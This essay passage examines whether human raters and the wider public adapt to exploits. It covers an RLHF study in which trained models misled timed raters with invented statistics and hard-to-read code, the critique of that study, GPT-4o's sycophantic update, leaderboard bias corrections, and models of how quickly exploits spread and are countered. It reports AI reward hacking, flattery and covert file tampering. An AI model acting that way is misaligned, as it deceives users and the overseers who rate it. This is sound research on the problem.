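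A month later the rater reads that chatbots make up statistics, and she starts checking them. Her old choice is still in the collection, and the reward model still scores B above A. What she has learned will not affect the chatbot until the developer collects new judgments, retrains the reward model and trains the chatbot again. Some training methods use the raters' choices directly, without a reward model, but those choices are equally old.

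### An experiment with timed raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether preference training makes a model better at fooling people. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge the results.

In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it separately against two reward models. They built one from 8,525 human judgments of similar arguments, and the other from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots.

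In the second task, the model wrote computer programs. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly try a few simple tests of their own. The rule matched raters' judgments almost as well as raters matched each other's.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether each answer to the questions was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training on 250 problems per task, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

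| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the models' outputs were correct only slightly more often. The raters' error rate was 58.5 percent, higher than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

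Raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the results. The error rate rose for 71, 76 and 90 percent of raters in the three setups, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, the models misled raters far less, which suggests that the original, imperfect rewards caused the problem.

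Training removed the signs that raters relied on. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which raters noticed. The programs that trained models wrote were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious weak spots that raters usually looked for first. One program passed all four tests that a rater wrote for it but only 26.8 percent of the full set.

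The experiment measured how people handled these outputs when they first saw them. If one person judged each program, each of the ten students saw about 25 programs from the trained model. They couldn't have learned what had fooled them from a smaller payment for a wrong judgment, so the study can't show whether more practice or better feedback would have helped.

### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

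They traced this to the code. The program cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. When they asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it judged that 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could not check the answers and could only reward arguments that sounded good.

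Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer chatbot model that could take in the whole passage. They also gave the passage to the reward model and let the chatbot reason before answering. The chatbot's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training; in the original setup it had stayed at about 50. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, the chatbot learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the length of the passages was only part of the explanation.

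The critics repaired only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human raters. A model with 72 percent accuracy still gives wrong answers, and nobody tested how convincing those answers were. In the programming task, the critics found that the code had cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

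A forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters without time to check a long source. The critics object that the original paper mentions neither choice, although it presents its training as standard practice.

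The critics are right on the main point, and the question-answering results are poor evidence that ordinary preference training teaches chatbots to mislead people. They are better evidence of what happens when nobody supplying the reward can check whether the answers are true. A rater who has three minutes with a 5,000-token passage is close to that position, and so is one who can't see some of the AI's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives the example of an AI system that answers a question as the user hoped and secretly alters a file so that the answer appears to be true. A rater who never inspects the file could see many such answers without learning anything from them.

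### How many lessons a rater gets

Companies seldom publish how many raters they use, how long raters stay or how often anyone tells them about their mistakes, but assumed figures can still show which factors matter. Suppose raters make 100,000 comparisons, 1 percent of which contain a particular exploit that works every time. Suppose also that raters later get corrective feedback on 5 percent of their errors.

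| | 50 raters | 5,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per rater | 2,000 | 20 |
| Exposures per rater | 20 | 0.2 |
| Lessons per rater | 1 | 0.01 |
| Raters who get at least one lesson | About 64% | About 1% |

The fifty raters get an average of one lesson each, typically after each has made about ten of their 20 mistakes. If simulated phishing is any guide, one lesson won't help much. Among 5,000 raters, four out of five never encounter the exploit, and most of the rest encounter it only once.

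Both groups get the same total, 1,000 exposures and 50 lessons. Fifty people in one office could warn each other after the first lesson, while 5,000 people working from home probably wouldn't. A manager could collect the corrections and add a warning to everyone's instructions, so only one person would need to spot the pattern. But the 5 percent of errors that somebody corrects are likely to be the easiest to spot. For an exploit that also fools the people who check the raters' work, the share corrected could be close to zero.

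Mistakes that are too rare for raters to learn from may still be common enough to affect the reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biased examples making up less than 1 percent of the training data could significantly bias a model towards a particular format, such as lists or bold text. These examples were added deliberately, so scattered human errors may have less effect, but that caveat doesn't cover cases where many raters make the same mistake, such as favouring answers with invented statistics.

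An organiser can also replace raters instead of teaching them. Wen and colleagues first hired 45 people for the question-answering task, gave each ten practice arguments, and dropped ten people, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. Screening this way is quick, but it requires practice items with known answers, so it can only catch weaknesses the organiser already knows how to test. And much of the feedback companies use comes from people they never screen. Wen and colleagues say it often comes from anonymous, untrained users who may spend a minute on a judgment.

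### Can fresh judgments repair the reward model?

Raters can judge new answers from the partly trained chatbot, and developers can use their choices to update the reward model before training continues. Any trick that training has found will appear in these new answers, and the better it has worked, the more often it will appear. The reward model then only has to be right about the kind of answers the chatbot currently writes. Developers also commonly penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, which limits how much it can exploit one version of the reward model before the next update.

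This works well when only the reward model is mistaken. Suppose it overrates answers that repeat the question three times. Raters find such answers irritating and reject them, so the next version of the reward model scores them lower.

If raters are fooled, their new judgments will repeat the mistake. If they still choose answers with invented figures 70 percent of the time, collecting ten times as many judgments will only give a more precise estimate of the 0.85 gap. Invented figures lose their advantage only when raters choose them less than half the time.

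Even then, the old judgments delay the repair. Suppose the collection contains 1,000 comparisons in which one answer has an invented figure, and that answer won 700 of them. The raters then become wiser and choose such answers only 40 percent of the time. After 200 new comparisons of this kind, answers with invented figures have won 780 out of 1,200, or 65 percent, and the reward model still favours them. Their wins and losses are equal only after 2,000 new comparisons. If invented figures appear in 1 percent of comparisons, the developer needs 200,000 new judgments, twice as many as in the original batch. If training has made them so common that they appear in 20 percent, 10,000 judgments are enough. A developer could instead discard the old batch or give it less weight, but the good judgments in it would also be lost or count for less.

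Training therefore makes an exploit more familiar to raters by making it more common. If fifty raters split those 10,000 comparisons, each would see an invented figure 40 times. But with feedback on 5 percent of their errors, each would be corrected at most twice, and the repair depends on raters having already learned to spot the exploit.

People who work on these methods disagree about how many corrections a reward model needs. A few rounds may be enough if correcting one invented statistic lowers the model's score for all invented statistics, but raters may never catch up if each variation needs its own correction. Optimists point out that larger models have learned more from each human judgment and that preference training has worked well commercially. Pessimists expect to need far more training once chatbots work on tasks that raters can't do themselves, while human judgments remain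 slow and expensive to collect.

A careful developer could also undo each mistake. After raters reject a trick, the developer would go back to an earlier saved version of the chatbot and repeat the training with the improved reward model, so that the final chatbot would never have been rewarded for the trick. This would take longer and would still depend on the raters rejecting the trick.

### The update that flattered everybody

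In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it praise and agree with users far too readily. This danger was already well known. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes made models more agreeable but less truthful.

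According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend long periods talking to each new model, thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it.

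Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. But the team responsible for the chatbot's tone called this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. In that account, the version had won the A/B test because users came back more often.

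The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update after about four days, whereas Facebook took 20 months to act against clickbait. OpenAI could move so fast because it had kept the old model and could switch everyone back at once, without waiting for raters to adapt or for a new reward model.

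It is less clear why the public objected to what test users had liked. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, and people can enjoy one compliment but be tired of them by the tenth. After the launch, users could also compare answers and discover that ChatGPT was praising everybody. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and paying too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That fits the idea that flattery wears off, but OpenAI's longer account gives no figures to confirm it.

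The episode is also a favourable case, because the flattery was absurd enough for people to notice. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, a month before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who described wonderful conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. People who feel this way are unlikely to press thumbs-down.

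### Correcting the votes instead of the voters

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has a similar problem in public. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one, and the site turns their votes into a ranking. Companies use the ranking to advertise their models, so they gain from anything that wins votes.

In August 2024, the site's operators tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method. The ordinary ranking gives each chatbot a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths, using the same formula as a reward model. The corrected ranking adds the differences in the answers' length, headings, bold text and lists to the formula. It estimates how much each feature affects the votes and leaves that effect out of the chatbots' strengths.

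LMSYS measures the length difference between two answers by dividing the gap in their token counts by their total, so a 20-token gap counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but a lot between answers of 20 and 40. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The next largest was 0.031, for lists. One unit of the scaled length difference would turn an even contest between two chatbots into a 56–44 win for the one with the longer answer. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

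The correction can also be too large. An answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better, and LMSYS acknowledges that its method can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. Separating them would take an experiment that varied length at random.

The voters had other weaknesses. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. When Arena corrected for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this version of Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests involving Llama 4 and changed its rules.

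Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records further repairs. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it corrected two biases in votes it had started collecting during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for how long answers take to load as well as for length and formatting.

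None of these corrections needed voters to learn anything. Once somebody has identified a bias and can measure it, a simple statistical adjustment can quickly remove much of its effect on the ranking, even from old votes. A developer could adjust a reward model in the same way. But somebody has to suspect the bias first, and some exploits, such as invented statistics, are hard to measure because counting tokens and headings doesn't detect them.

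A correction for style may not work everywhere, either. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when chatbots searched the web, and it went back to uncorrected rankings for those answers while it investigated.

The same statistics, calculated from voting records that cover several years, could show whether voters adapt. If people were learning to discount long answers, the effect of length on their votes should shrink from month to month. A single set of figures from 2024 can't show that change.

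### Graders that are not people

Human raters already do little of the scoring during training. In October 2024, LMArena wrote that developers optimise most language models with a reward model or an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to grade answers in place of a person.

AI judges share some of the raters' weaknesses. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges put style above factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences didn't match concrete measures of knowledge, safety or following instructions. AI judges also favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a correction that estimates which answer a judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. The correction raised the correlation between the judge's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, but Arena's ranking comes from voters who have biases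 of their own.

AI judges may be easier to improve than people. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators penalized factual errors less than bad grammar or excessive brevity. Asking for separate verdicts on qualities such as accuracy, instead of one overall verdict, significantly improved the AI judges' evaluations, especially of facts, but made no significant difference to those of crowd workers.

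Automatic checks don't rely on taste, because a program passes or fails a test regardless of how confident the explanation beside it sounds. But a check can only catch the errors its tests cover. Wen and colleagues' experiment rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, which led to code that fooled people. When the researchers used every available test, the problem largely went away.

By 2026, leaderboards were also moving in this direction. In June, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The ranking used signs such as whether users downloaded the resulting files or had to try again, rather than votes alone. In October, Arena replaced its simple rules for spotting failed commands with an AI judge, because the rules had flagged correct tests as failures and missed some hidden errors.

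Published data don't show what share of the training signal still comes from people. Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong. Human preferences remain hard to replace for advice, explanation and conversation, where a chatbot can most easily please people with confidence and flattery.

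## When does discovery outrun adaptation?

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update after about four days, while patent medicines kept selling for generations. A small model helps to show where such a gap can come from. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions. It follows one exploit and uses four quantities:

- n is the number of reported successes it takes to set off a general warning. A success is one occasion on which the exploit fools somebody.
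- d is the chance that somebody notices and reports a given success.
- v is the number of successes per day.
- g is the number of days a warning takes to reach most people.

Reports come in at a rate of dv per day, so n of them take n/(dv) days. The time until most people are resistant is therefore

T = n/(dv) + g

If the exploit keeps succeeding v times a day until then, the number of successes before resistance is

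S = vT = n/d + vg

If an exploit succeeds 500 times a day (v) and people notice and report one success in ten (d = 0.1), 50 reports arrive each day. A warning that requires 1,000 reports (n) then goes out after 20 days. If the warning takes another 90 days to spread (g), the whole response takes 110 days (T), during which the exploit succeeds 55,000 times (S). If people notice and report only one success in a thousand (d = 0.001), a report arrives every two days and T rises to 2,090 days, or nearly six years.

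| Case | d | v | g | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 500 | 90 | 110 days | 55,000 |
| Twice as many successes a day | 0.1 | 1,000 | 90 | 100 days | 100,000 |
| Warning spreads ten times as fast | 0.1 | 500 | 9 | 29 days | 14,500 |
| Hard to notice | 0.001 | 500 | 90 | 2,090 days | 1,045,000 |
| Hard to notice, fast warning | 0.001 | 500 | 9 | 2,009 days | 1,004,500 |

Faster warnings prevent most of the harm from the easily noticed exploit but almost none from the less noticeable one. A more aggressive attacker triggers the warning sooner, but still fools n/d people before the warning goes out and fools more people while the warning spreads.

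The hard-to-notice case assumes that only victims send in reports, which is often false. Suppose the exploit fails nine times for every success, and 1 percent of the people who see through it report it. That adds 45 reports a day, and T drops from 2,090 days to about 112. So an exploit stays hidden for years only if the people it doesn't fool either don't notice it or don't report it. Crude phishing emails don't meet that condition, but a slight slant in an assistant's answers might.

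The formula also leaves out delays in reporting. If victims take six months to discover the deception, T grows by six months. Official warnings can be slow even when an attack is conspicuous. *Scam Pandemic* (2021), a study of phishing during COVID-19, found that warnings from governments and major industry organisations lagged behind the attacks.

### How many exploits are live at once

So far nothing in the model depends on how fast anybody finds new exploits. To add that, let r be the number of new exploits that come into use each day. An exploit is live from its first use until most of its targets can resist it. Let T be the average number of days an exploit stays live.

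Little's law, a theorem about queues, gives the average number of live exploits as r × T, where r is the rate at which exploits are found and T is the average time each one stays live. The law applies to anything that arrives, stays a while and leaves, such as shoppers in a supermarket. Little (2011) explains in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* that the law holds because a customer waiting in line adds to both the number of people present and the total waiting time at once.

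With T at 110 days, one new exploit a month gives an average of about 4 live exploits, and one a day gives 110. Making the monthly search ten times faster would raise the average to about 36. In this example, the average would rise more, to about 69, if the search kept its monthly pace but found only exploits that are a hundred times harder to notice.

The law also holds for each type of item separately. Suppose a search finds one exploit a day, and a tenth of them are hard to notice. The easily noticed ones contribute 0.9 per day × 110 days = 99 live exploits, and the others contribute 0.1 per day × 2,090 days = 209. About two thirds of the live exploits would then be hard to notice, even if nobody had set out to find that kind, because people get rid of the easily noticed ones sooner.

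According to Little, the law measures what has already happened and doesn't forecast. The averages above also assume that r and T have stayed the same for a long time. After its first month, a search that finds one exploit a day would have left about 30 live, whichever kind it was finding.

Malaria research uses a very similar product. *An antigenic diversification threshold for falciparum malaria transmission at high endemicity* (He and Pascual, 2021) multiplies the rate at which new variants of a parasite gene become established by the average lifespan of a new variant. In the paper's simulations, new variants accumulated when this "innovation number" was above 1 and died out when it was below. For exploits, a value of 1 corresponds to one new exploit every 110 days, but the threshold is less sharp. If discoveries come at random, people would face no live exploit about 37 percent of the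 time at that rate, and about 3 percent of the time at one discovery a month.

### Spreading an attack over many exploits

An attacker could use several exploits in rotation so that each one stays rare. Suppose the total stays at 500 successes a day.

| Exploits in use | Successes a day for each | T | S for each | Attacker needs a new one every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 110 days | 55,000 | 110 days |
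| 10 | 50 | 290 days | 14,500 | 29 days |
| 100 | 5 | 2,090 days | 10,450 | 21 days |

Rotating exploits lengthens T as much as making an exploit hard to notice does. But each exploit then yields fewer successes, because fewer people fall for it while the warning spreads. The attacker has to find replacements more often to reach the same total, so an attacker with few exploits would do better to use each one as heavily as possible. Automated search makes rotation practical, but doesn't by itself give an attacker a reason to rotate.

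An attacker who rotates among exploits may avoid warnings if old reports stop counting. Suppose a warning requires 1,000 reports from the last 90 days, and the share of successes that are reported, d, is 0.1. An exploit that succeeds 50 times a day then produces five reports a day, or at most 450 in any 90 days, so the warning never goes out. The attacker could use the same ten exploits forever. Any exploit that succeeds fewer than about 111 times a day would escape. Rotation can also keep each kind of message below the share at which people stop trusting it, and d itself may be lower for rare exploits.

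*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) calculates the chance that a phishing campaign fools at least one employee before an employee or software raises the alarm. Sending more messages makes both a click and an alarm more likely, so a small campaign can work best. If 3 percent of recipients click, 1.5 percent report the message and software flags 1 percent, the attacker does best with 26 messages and succeeds undetected 28 percent of the time. If AI wrote messages that 30 percent clicked on and only 0.5 percent reported, nine messages would be enough for an 84 percent chance. Software that caught a quarter of the messages would bring the chance back down to 28 percent. These inputs are rough guesses, and the calculation assumes that each message is different enough for people to judge it afresh.

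### How many kinds of exploit there are

Defenders can counter rotation by pooling reports. If the ten exploits are alike, the pooled reports reach 1,000 in 20 days, and one warning covers them all. Let K be the number of exploit classes, and assume that learning to resist one exploit gives full resistance to every other in its class.

Suppose K is 20, all classes are equally easy to find, and a search makes one discovery a day. It will take about 72 days on average to find every class, and people will become resistant to the last one 110 days later. A search ten times as fast would find them all in about a week, and people would be resistant to everything after about 117 days. In both cases, the total damage is at most 20 × 55,000, or 1.1 million successes. When K is small, a faster search makes things worse at first, with up to 20 classes live at once, but it runs out of new classes sooner.

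With a million classes of exploit, a daily search would make 3,650 discoveries in ten years, and only about seven would belong to a class already found. The number of live exploits would stay near 110 for centuries. Adaptation would still catch up in principle, because the number of classes is finite, but each class needs its own thousand reports and its own warning, and nobody can absorb a million warnings.

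*Understanding the HIV coreceptor switch from a dynamical perspective* describes a model with a comparable limit. In the model, a general immune response can't fully control the virus by itself. Responses to particular strains make up the difference until the number of strains passes a critical value, and then the virus escapes control. The comparison offers little support for any claim about people, and such models are disputed even among immunologists. *Modelling the Course of an HIV Infection* describes one of the first models to include viral diversity as among the most influential and most fiercely debated.

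Software provides some actual data on whether searches run dry. Lohn and Jackson describe the rate of finding new vulnerabilities as

R = C × t^−α

where t is the time spent searching in weeks, C is the initial rate and α measures how quickly the finds dry up. If α is above 1, the total approaches a limit, and if it is below 1, the total keeps growing. Fuzzers, programs that feed software randomly altered inputs until it crashes, had an α between 2 and 4. Groups of people who looked for bugs in return for payment had an α of about 0.4. With α at 3 and the C that Lohn and Jackson estimate, a fuzzer would find about 43 vulnerabilities in total, nearly all of them in the first few months. The people would find roughly 100 in the first year and 420 in ten.

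The difference seems to come largely from the searcher, since unimaginative programs ran out of things they could find while people kept finding more. We may therefore learn little about K from a search for human weaknesses that seems to have stopped finding new ones.

### Warnings that travel from person to person

In the formula for T, nobody learns anything until n reports have triggered a general warning. But a victim can warn her friends the same evening. Epidemiologists have modelled this kind of warning for diseases, where people who hear of a nearby case take more care.

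In *The spread of awareness and its impact on epidemic outbreaks*, Funk, Gilad and colleagues (2009) found that when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, awareness makes an outbreak smaller but doesn't change whether one can start. Awareness concentrated around the cases can stop the disease completely if the infection rate is below a threshold. It works best when people are warned by the same contacts who might infect them. In *The impact of awareness on epidemic spreading in networks*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2012) also found that local awareness can make an outbreak less likely, while awareness of the overall situation can't. Funk told Scientific Computing World that the 2009 work "remains a theoretical model".

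These results apply best to exploits that victims pass on, such as a false story or a message from a friend's hacked account, because the person who sent the exploit can also send the correction. The results apply less well to a program that contacts everyone directly, because the next target may have no connection to the last one. They apply even less well to private conversations with a chatbot, because friends may not know there was anything to warn each other about.

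### Races between attackers and defenders

Security researchers have built models in which both attackers and defenders get faster. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), by Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, models software vulnerabilities that attract more and more attackers until defenders discover and then repair them. In the paper's starting example, the attackers on a vulnerability multiply at a rate of 0.15, while defenders discover vulnerabilities at a rate of 0.25 and get through the repair queue at an effective rate of 0.20. Attackers successfully exploit each vulnerability an average of 34 times.

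In the next scenario, AI doubles both sides' capabilities. The defenders' rates rise to 0.50 and 1.20, but the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55. Because attackers now multiply faster than defenders make discoveries, the average number of attacks has no upper limit. Most vulnerabilities are still attacked a limited number of times, but the rare ones that stay hidden for long attract so many attackers that they dominate the average.

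This result depends on doubling only some of the model's rates. Cosandal and colleagues doubled the rate at which attackers attract others but not the rate at which attackers leave, so net growth rose almost fourfold. If every rate doubled, including the arrival of new vulnerabilities, everything would happen twice as fast and the average would still be 34. Their finding that the slower of the two defensive steps decides the outcome is more robust. The same is true of T, where faster warnings hardly help if nobody notices the exploit.

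*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) divides the effect of a little more AI for the attacker by the effect of a little more for the defender. If this ratio is above 1, the attacker gains more. Once the race is under way, the attacker gets an extra benefit because its AI also makes existing defences less effective. An attacker who learned to avoid whatever makes people complain would get this benefit by lowering d.

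For software, the slow step is often getting people to install a fix that already exists. Lohn and Jackson report that for about half of all vulnerabilities, half of the affected systems had the patch within about 100 days. In their model, the share of systems open to attack peaks at 41 percent after 55 days and is still 8.5 percent after a year. Installing patches faster reduces this exposure substantially, but writing them faster has little effect. Warnings for people may have the same problem, since a warning written in an afternoon takes months to reach everyone.

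### When the assumptions fail

**Partial transfer.** Suppose that learning about one exploit makes the others in its class 80 percent less effective. A new exploit from that class gets 100 successes a day instead of 500, so reports arrive more slowly and T rises from 110 days to 190. It achieves 19,000 successes, about a third of the original 55,000, although it is only a fifth as effective. A small K then no longer limits the total damage, because each class can keep supplying weakened exploits. The classes may also change over time. *Phylodynamic theory of persistence, extinction and speciation of rapidly adapting pathogens* (Yan, Neher and Shraiman, 2019) shows that a fast-changing pathogen can stay ahead of immunity for a long time before it dies out or splits into two strains so different that immunity to one doesn't cover the other.

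If people lose their resistance to a class after F days, that class is live for a fraction T/(T + F) of the time. With F at 150 days, about as long as people remembered some security lessons when quizzed, the fraction is 42 percent. An attacker with 20 classes would then have eight or nine live at any time without finding another. Forgetting is an even stronger reason than partial transfer to doubt that a small K protects people.

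A warning lasts only if people repeat it often enough to offset forgetting. In Funk, Gilad and Jansen's model in *Endemic disease, awareness, and local behavioural response* (2010), a warning dies out unless each informed person passes it on to more than one other before forgetting it. If each passes it on to two others, half of the population is informed in the long run. *IPSR Model* (2025), on warning people about misinformation before they meet it, also treats the protection as weak and temporary. Even with such resistance, the threat may persist. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) argue in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* that people's reactions to an epidemic can turn a single peak into a plateau or repeated waves.

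If 5 percent of the successes come from people who never learn, the exploit still succeeds 25 times a day after everyone else has become resistant. These successes would take six years to equal the 55,000 that came before. A fraudster working by hand might give up at that rate, but one using a program that sends messages for almost nothing has no reason to stop.

**Warnings that people don't believe or can't use.** Funk and colleagues calculated in 2010 that if a warning only halves people's susceptibility, something that each victim would otherwise pass on to more than two others can keep spreading even after everyone has heard the warning. The phishing lessons at UC San Diego Health lowered the odds of clicking by only 9.5 percent. If a warning did no better than that, the limit would be about 1.1 others. Shortening T would help little in such cases, because most people go on falling for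 the exploit after the warning arrives.

### What nobody has measured

*Disrupting the scammer lifecycle* (2025), which models scammers and their victims, notes a significant gap in the research on continuous mathematical models of scams. Measurements are even scarcer. For exploits that an AI system might find, nobody has published good estimates of d, r or K, or of how much resistance transfers within a class and how long it lasts. The persuasion experiments come closest to measuring v, but they show how many people change their minds, not how many were fooled.

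Employers could measure d for email with simulated phishing, because they know about every simulated message and every report. Lohn and Jackson cite figures in which the chance that anybody reported a phishing campaign rose from about 20 percent in 2016 to almost 40 percent in 2019. Measuring d for a misleading answer from an assistant would be harder, because researchers would have to know which answers misled people even when those people didn't realize it.

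K, the number of exploit classes, may be easier to estimate than it looks. Researchers could run a search until it found 100 exploits, then count how many pairs belonged to the same class. If classes are equally easy to find, ten such pairs would suggest about 500 classes, and none would suggest thousands or more. To decide whether two exploits belong to the same class, researchers would have to teach people to resist one and then test whether they also resist the other.

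## Can machine filters take over the defence?

In the model above, a warning takes 90 days to reach most people. A filter automatically blocks, demotes or flags messages before a person judges them, and can cut that delay to hours. Once an email company learns of a new scam, it can update the filter for all its customers, including those who would have ignored a warning or forgotten it.

Suppose a filter update needs only ten reports and takes a tenth of a day. By the formula S = n/d + vg, the easily noticed exploit then succeeds about 150 times before the filter stops it, instead of 55,000, and the hard-to-notice exploit about 10,000 times instead of 1,045,000. But an exploit that nobody reports keeps working unless it resembles something the filter already blocks.

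### How email filters work

A simple spam filter compares a new message with old ones that people have sorted. Suppose half of all email is spam, the word "prize" is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate email, and links to week-old websites are 20 times as common. If the two clues are independent, a message with both is 200 times as likely to be spam as legitimate, so the filter blocks it. When a user reports a message that got through, the filter counts its features against similar messages in future.

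Google claims in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. At those rates, roughly 14 million unwanted emails a day would still get through. Google does not give a false-alarm rate alongside these figures.

Independent tests also show high rates, but not for every product. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026) covers products that companies buy to protect their email. The table combines its March results with some from Virus Bulletin's June test.

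| Product | Test | Spam caught | Missed per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | March 2026 | 99.979% | 21 |
| Coro | March 2026 | 92.759% | 7,241 |
| Coro | June 2026 | 99.925% | 75 |
| Bluepex | June 2026 | 99.898% | 102 |

Coro missed nearly a hundred times as much spam in March as in June. If an update caused the improvement, every customer benefited without having to learn anything. The test emails may also have changed, however. All these rates include only spam that somebody has recognised as spam.

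### How spammers responded

Spammers learned to alter their text so that people could still read it but filters couldn't. Google (2023) lists lookalike characters, invisible characters and padding with extra keywords among their methods. A filter that looks for "prize" may miss the word if one letter is a lookalike from another alphabet.

Google changed how Gmail's spam filter converts text into numbers, so that altered spellings affect it less. Google reports that this improved spam detection by 38 percent and reduced false alarms by 19.4 percent. A filter that already blocks nearly all spam can't block 38 percent more of it, so the 38 percent probably refers to one part of the system or to spam that the old version missed. The change also cut the filter's computing needs by 83 percent, which matters because a defender has to process everybody's email.

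Attackers also vary their messages constantly. Bursztein and Oliveira (2019) reported in *Understanding why phishing attacks are so effective and how to mitigate them* that Gmail blocked more than 100 million phishing emails a day, and that 68 percent of them were variations nobody had seen. That is about 68 million variations a day, far more than people could warn each other about. Gmail blocked them anyway, so its filter must have detected something they shared with earlier attacks. But the figure leaves out the emails that got through, which may have been the most original.

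Artificial intelligence has made it easier to vary messages. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, reports on a study in which AI had generated over 51 percent of spam. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told Columbia Magazine that criminals were using it mainly to improve their writing, which probably helped them get past filters. Good English can help a message fool both filters and readers, whereas swapping in a lookalike letter may fool a filter but make the message look odd to its reader.

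Defenders can use language models too. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two of them on a collection that included 19,800 emails generated from 3,300 real ones. Both were good at detecting phishing without special training, but they struggled to separate spam from valid email, partly because people disagree about the difference.

### The hours before a warning

Even a fast update leaves time for an attack to work. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured this delay for phishing websites. Many fake sites load images from the company they imitate, so the researchers could use a financial company's records to see when people visited the fakes. They counted 4.8 million victims between October 2018 and September 2019.

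The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Defenders detected it after nine hours, and browser warnings took another seven to reach full effect, which left only about five hours before the last victim's visit. Nearly 38 percent of victims' visits to an attack came after it was detected.

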